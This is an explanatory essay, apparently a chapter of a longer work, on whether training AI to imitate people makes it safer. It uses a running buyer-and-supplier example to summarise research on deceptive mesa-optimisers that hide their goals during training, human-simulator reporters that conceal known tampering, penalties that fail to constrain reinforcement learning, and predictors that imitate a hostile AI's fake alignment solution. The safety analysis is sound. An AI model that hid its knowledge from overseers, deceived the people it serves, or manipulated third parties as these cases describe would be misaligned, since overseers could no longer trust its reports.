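An AI that learns to maximise Hana's ratings can do well by misleading her, because she can rate only what she notices. An AI that learns to copy her gets no reward for misleading her, since a perfect copy does only what she would do. Some researchers therefore consider imitation one of the safer ways to build a very capable AI. If they are right, the added safety may justify letting the AI repeat some of her mistakes about Tom.

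### Why a good imitator might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, ask whether an advanced AI trained to imitate people would take complete control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has gained such control, and very few people with that control would accept extinction. An AI that did both would be a very poor imitation of any person, so an AI that imitates people well should do neither.

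The argument is about extinction and doesn't rule out ordinary harm. If Hana invents rival quotes to frighten suppliers, a good copy of her will invent them too.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. Most of these describe a part of the imitator that pursues its own goal. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that an AI that can simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only produces a plan, and something else has to carry it out. To predict how Hana will answer one of Tom's tricks, an AI may have to work out the trick, but it uses the result only to predict her next email. Cohen and Hutter add that imitating people requires only human planning, which is "a bit lazy" and doesn't use every resource on Earth.

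David Krueger raised a related worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan only so far ahead, but an AI that learns to plan from their behaviour might learn to plan without that limit. Suppose Hana stops looking for a better price after a few calls. An AI that learned to look for the lowest price, but not when to stop, might do things to Tom's business that she would never consider. Cohen and Hutter answer that such an AI would predict her badly, because her records repeatedly show her stopping. If a small change to the AI would improve its predictions, training would probably make that change.

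Another argument is that part of the network could have its own goal, cooperate during training so that training doesn't change it, and act on the goal once people start using the AI. Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove this part. While it cooperates, it only approves the imitation, and a fixed "yes" would do that equally well. Training would therefore redirect its capacity to something more useful, such as predicting exceptions. They concede that this answer depends on how engineers design the network and isn't conclusive.

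Nobody can yet run the decisive experiment, which would need an imitator strong enough to take control, so both sides rely on argument. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict AIs that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, but not to apply the same rules to imitators.

### Less skill at manipulation

The imitator's second-hand model of Tom could also protect him. An AI that copies Hana should try only what she would think of trying, whereas an AI that maximises profit benefits from the most accurate model of Tom it can build, including which of his worries would make him sign a bad contract.

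The opening post of the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether many fast imitations of people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. One commenter compares two AIs that try to trick a particular person with a fake email. The first plans directly and has a perfect model of the target, so it can test each email on that model before sending it. The second has a perfect model of a human trainer, but knows the target only through the trainer's rough idea of them. The commenter counts this limited knowledge as a weakness of imitation because the imitators would have to compete with planners, but it benefits the person who receives the email.

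Suppose one email in a hundred would fool Tom, and Hana has no idea which. A copy of her that sends one email has a 1% chance of success. A planner that tests a thousand emails on an accurate model of Tom will almost certainly find one that works. But if a company has a thousand copies of Hana each write to a different supplier like Tom, they will fool about ten, so the limit on the skill behind each email doesn't limit the total harm.

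The limit is also easy to remove. In the bargaining experiments by Lewis and colleagues, an imitation network got more from its deals with people once it could simulate their replies before choosing a message. An imitator may also use facts about Tom that Hana doesn't know, since many models' own knowledge affects the characters they play. The benefit is still a prediction, because no published study appears to have tested whether an AI trained to copy one person manipulates others less than an AI trained on results.

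### More power than people usually have

*Just Imitate Humans?* proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them things, recording what they type in response, and training an AI to imitate the group. The people could be happy volunteers who earnestly try to follow instructions. One commenter objects that people are reasonably benign when they have little power over others, but that this can change quickly in unusual situations. The plan would record people while they have little power and then run many fast copies, which would have far more power.

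Hana wrote her emails when Tom had other customers, so they don't show how she would treat him if ten thousand copies of her bought most of the world's hinges and could ruin him with one message. Cohen and Hutter's argument has the same gap, because nobody has ever controlled humanity and no imitator has data on what a person does after gaining that control. Their claim that few people would accept extinction is plausible without such data, but it is less reassuring about smaller abuses, which people with great power have often committed.

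Other objections concern how the AI uses its capacity. To imitate Hana well, an AI has to learn that she is impatient on Fridays and that one supplier's name reminds her of an old quarrel. An AI that learns from results can ignore these details and use that capacity to predict Tom. Some commenters therefore expect dangerous AIs to arrive before accurate imitators. One argues that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much narrower target than human-level AI in general, and needs more specific and expensive data.

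The reply in the discussion is that an imitator needs to predict only a few people in situations they will face, while an AI planning to take over the world has to consider how large numbers of people would respond to many possible plans. Small mistakes about Hana's quirks also seem unlikely to turn her copy into something that doesn't care about human life. Nobody in the discussion settles which task is harder. The objection looks right for narrow tasks, since programs such as KataGo play Go very well without learning to predict people.

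Another objection is about the order in which an AI learns. Its early attempts to act like a person would be somewhat inaccurate, and more training could improve them either by making the AI's aims more human or by making it cleverer at working out what a human would do and then doing it. The commenter who raises this objection thinks the second is more likely, and would leave an AI with human manners, strange aims and more intelligence than the person it copied. Cohen and Hutter's answer to Krueger applies here if training continues until no such difference is left, but developers may stop earlier.

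### When the third party is an AI

One participant in the discussion likes the idea of imitating AI safety researchers and letting the copies solve the remaining safety problems. These researchers predict what AI systems will do, so an AI takes Tom's place as the third party. An overseer, who decides which of an AI's actions to check, also has to predict an AI. A copy of either would repeat people's mistakes about AI systems.

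*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* reports one such mistake. In the experiment, 72 students played a guessing game in which the target is two thirds of the average guess. Each played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and the share choosing zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate so that all three players could share the prize.

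Both models actually chose 50, so any lower number would have won, and the students' mistake did not affect their result. An AI that copied the students would also have won, and nobody could have told from its score that it had misjudged its opponents.

Some of the difference may come from practice, since every student played against people first. In one session, this version of the game against people was also the students' first task. Leaving that session out reduces the gap between the averages from 6 points to 4.1, which is no longer statistically significant. The students also played against early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 16 in a similar game against students, so an expectation that was wrong about early models can be more accurate for later ones.

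An overseer also has to judge what an AI can do from the few things she has seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgments. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

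For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did revise their estimates, the revisions were often wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity, participants became more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it failed. It also correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical problem.

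People are better at predicting what another person can do than what a model can do. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants did quite well at predicting whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but much worse when predicting a model. The researchers attribute this to models not having human patterns of expertise, such as the fact that someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. They also think people's predictions may improve as they get used to models.

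Vafa and colleagues show how a more capable model can make more mistakes in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler, single-variable calculus. If people use the first only for arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics, the second will make more mistakes.

To compare real models, they scored people's estimates with

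score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the chance that people give it of being right, and α is how much a wrong answer matters. The researchers rescaled the average so that 1 is perfect. Someone who cares equally about both kinds of answer (α = 1) should use the model when b is at least 50%. Someone for whom α is 99 should require 99%.

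| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence that larger models do worse than smaller ones is weak, because the scores at 99% differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores also rest on a small language model's estimates of what people would believe. But they do suggest a problem with every model. When α is very large, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. A score near 0.38 therefore means people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

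Suppose an overseer named Ines approves a coding agent's changes without reading them if she thinks they are at least 95% likely to be correct. She has watched the agent fix a very hard bug, so she thinks its fix for an easy bug is 97% likely to be correct. The true chance is 80%. An AI trained to imitate her approvals also lets the easy fixes through, and one in five contains a fault. Ines might grow suspicious after a few failures, but an AI that imitates her as she was before them would keep approving changes, faster than any human reviewer could.

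### What a human-like answer can hide

Yudkowsky's argument about predictors allows that the AI that copies Ines might contain a much better estimate of the agent's reliability than hers. Its approvals would still look the same.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem with an AI that learns to predict what cameras will show. A planning program then looks for actions that lead to good-looking video. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the video looks fine while something terrible happens. To predict the video correctly, the AI needs information about the tampering, but the video doesn't contain it.

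Their example is a vault with a diamond in it. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. The owners could train a second system, the *reporter*, to read the first AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" People would supply the correct answers for simple cases that they can judge from the video. At least two kinds of reporter would learn to give those answers:

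- a *direct translator*, which puts the AI's own information about the diamond into words;
- a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

In the simple cases, the translator and the human simulator give identical answers, so the training can't distinguish them. After the theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

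A human simulator is an imitator with a nested model. It predicts what a person believes the thief has done, so it repeats the mistake the thief wanted that person to make. If Hana's employer trained an AI on her answers to "Can we trust Tom?", the result could also be a human simulator. The AI might have detected from Tom's invoices that he is overcharging and still answer yes, as Hana would.

Rewarding more varied answers may not solve this. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A human simulator's answers should vary less than a translator's, because a person's conclusion depends only on the video. But a human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person would give the diamond a 90% chance of being safe, this reporter answers "safe" in 90% of such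 cases and "stolen" in the rest. Its answers vary with the internal state but are no more informative about the diamond. When simulating the person is much simpler and faster than translating, simulating the person and randomizing the answers is too, so training might produce this reporter instead of a translator.

The vault is a thought experiment, but experiments with GPT-6 Sol's role-playing and Karvonen's chess model found similar gaps. A safety test based only on an imitator's human-like answers can therefore miss some of its abilities. If testers ask a copy of Hana to talk Tom into a bad contract, it may fail only because Hana would have.

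### What further training could release

According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), developers train all leading language models beyond imitation, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a base model that only predicts text. The same kind of penalty kept the Diplomacy programs close to human play. If the base model predicts a trusted person, the penalty is meant to prevent the AI from doing anything that person wouldn't do.

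Cohen and colleagues show that this protection becomes unreliable for an advanced AI when the base model is a *Bayesian* predictor, which weighs many possible explanations of the trusted person's behaviour. A simple case suggests why. Hana would never invent a rival quote, but an AI that has seen only some of her emails can't be certain. Suppose it gives the lie a probability of 1% and an honest offer 99%. The lie is worth 9 to her firm and the honest offer 5. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, the formula given earlier for a single decision raises the lie's probability from 1% to 97%. If the base model had given the lie a probability of one in a million, the formula would have raised it to only 0.3%. The penalty therefore keeps the lie unlikely only if the base model gives it a low enough probability to begin with, and that probability is likely to be highest in situations where nobody has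 watched Hana.

Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter rule that the AI should avoid anything the trusted person *might not* do. They would base it on an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain. For example, an AI that had never seen Hana deal with a bankrupt supplier would pass the first such case to her. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but computing the method exactly is currently impractical, so a real system would have to approximate it.

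Further training could also lead the AI to use knowledge it had not used while imitating. Rewarding it for low prices, for example, could lead it to exploit signs of Tom's money troubles that Hana has never noticed. Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety covers the AI only before this training. The AI's behavior could change even if its internal settings hardly do, so a test of the imitator is weak evidence about what the AI will do after further training.

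### People who consult predicted people

Christiano has proposed a way to get more than human ability by imitating humans. In his scheme, called HCH (for "humans consulting HCH"), a person answers a question with the help of assistants. Each assistant is a prediction of what the same person would answer with the help of more such assistants, and so on. Hana could plan a year of purchases by giving questions about the steel market to one predicted Hana and questions about the suppliers to another, which could pass questions about Tom to a third. Every step would still be something she might have done herself.

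The scheme helps most when Hana lacks time. A predicted Hana who spends a simulated week on Tom's old emails might discover that he accepts low offers more often than she thought. But if she misjudges Tom because of how she interprets those emails, all the copies will make the same mistake, and asking ten of them will make her more confident without correcting it.

Copying errors can also add up, as they do in a chain of imitators. If Hana consults three predicted Hanas and each consults three more, her answer depends on 12 predictions. If each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 11%. Hana also has to decide how far to trust each answer. The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that she would do this well if the copies failed the way people do, but badly if they failed the way language models do.

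### Predicting a world that contains other AIs

A predictor may also start predicting AI systems instead of people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a system that predicts which text would appear in the world, given the text it has seen so far. If the prompt is the start of a brilliant piece of research, the continuation depends on who or what probably wrote it. The paper compares this with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been human masters, but by 2022 at least one was almost certainly a program.

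If a prompt asks for something beyond human ability, the model may predict what a powerful and hostile AI would write. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that people completely solve AI alignment within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists in secret and would publish a fake solution. If the prompt implies that a full solution appeared within the year, then by the model's estimates a hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to have written it. A weak model would imitate such an AI imperfectly, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human who was doing their best to act like a hostile AI either.

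This weakens Cohen and Hutter's answer to the suggestion that an imitator might take over the world by continuing a story in which an AI does so. They reply that the story's author is human and can't write a plan that would really work. The reply fails if the imitator predicts that the author is an AI.

Feeding a model's answers back into it, as HCH would do, makes the problem worse. Suppose people have a one in ten chance of making the progress each round requires in the time available. After three rounds, the probability that people did the work falls to one in 1,000, the same as the probability that a hostile AI did. After a fourth, people are ten times less likely than the hostile AI, whose probability stays the same because it could fake any amount of progress. Hubinger and colleagues think this rules out most schemes that pass pieces of a problem from one predicted researcher to the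 next.

They prefer separate short tasks whose answers don't feed into each other. But if each task has a 1% chance of producing a hostile AI's answer, a hundred tasks will produce one on average. They also suggest that developers could make their requests harder gradually and stop when the answers no longer improve, since harder requests would then add risk without any benefit.

Their only direct evidence is a short article on the future of AI that GPT-3.5 wrote for them, which ended with a statement that "an AI writer" had written it. The rest of their case is argument. The article is weak support because the model had been trained to follow instructions, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI, and because the same prompt later gave different results.

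Other predictors cause a different problem, because predictions can change what people do. Suppose many furniture makers consult an AI about their suppliers. If it predicts that Tom's firm will fail, his customers leave and the firm has a 99% chance of failing. If it predicts survival, the firm has a 90% chance of surviving. An AI that considered its own influence and aimed only for accuracy would predict failure. Hubinger and colleagues note that ordinary training neither rewards nor discourages such reasoning, because a model's predictions can't affect text that people have already written.

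It wouldn't be enough for the model to ignore its own influence, since other AIs may be predicting it and acting on their predictions. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the model to predict a world with no powerful AIs, for instance one in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. A safety researcher in that world could still work on theory but would have no powerful AIs to test it on, so they couldn't find out whether people's present expectations of such AIs are wrong.
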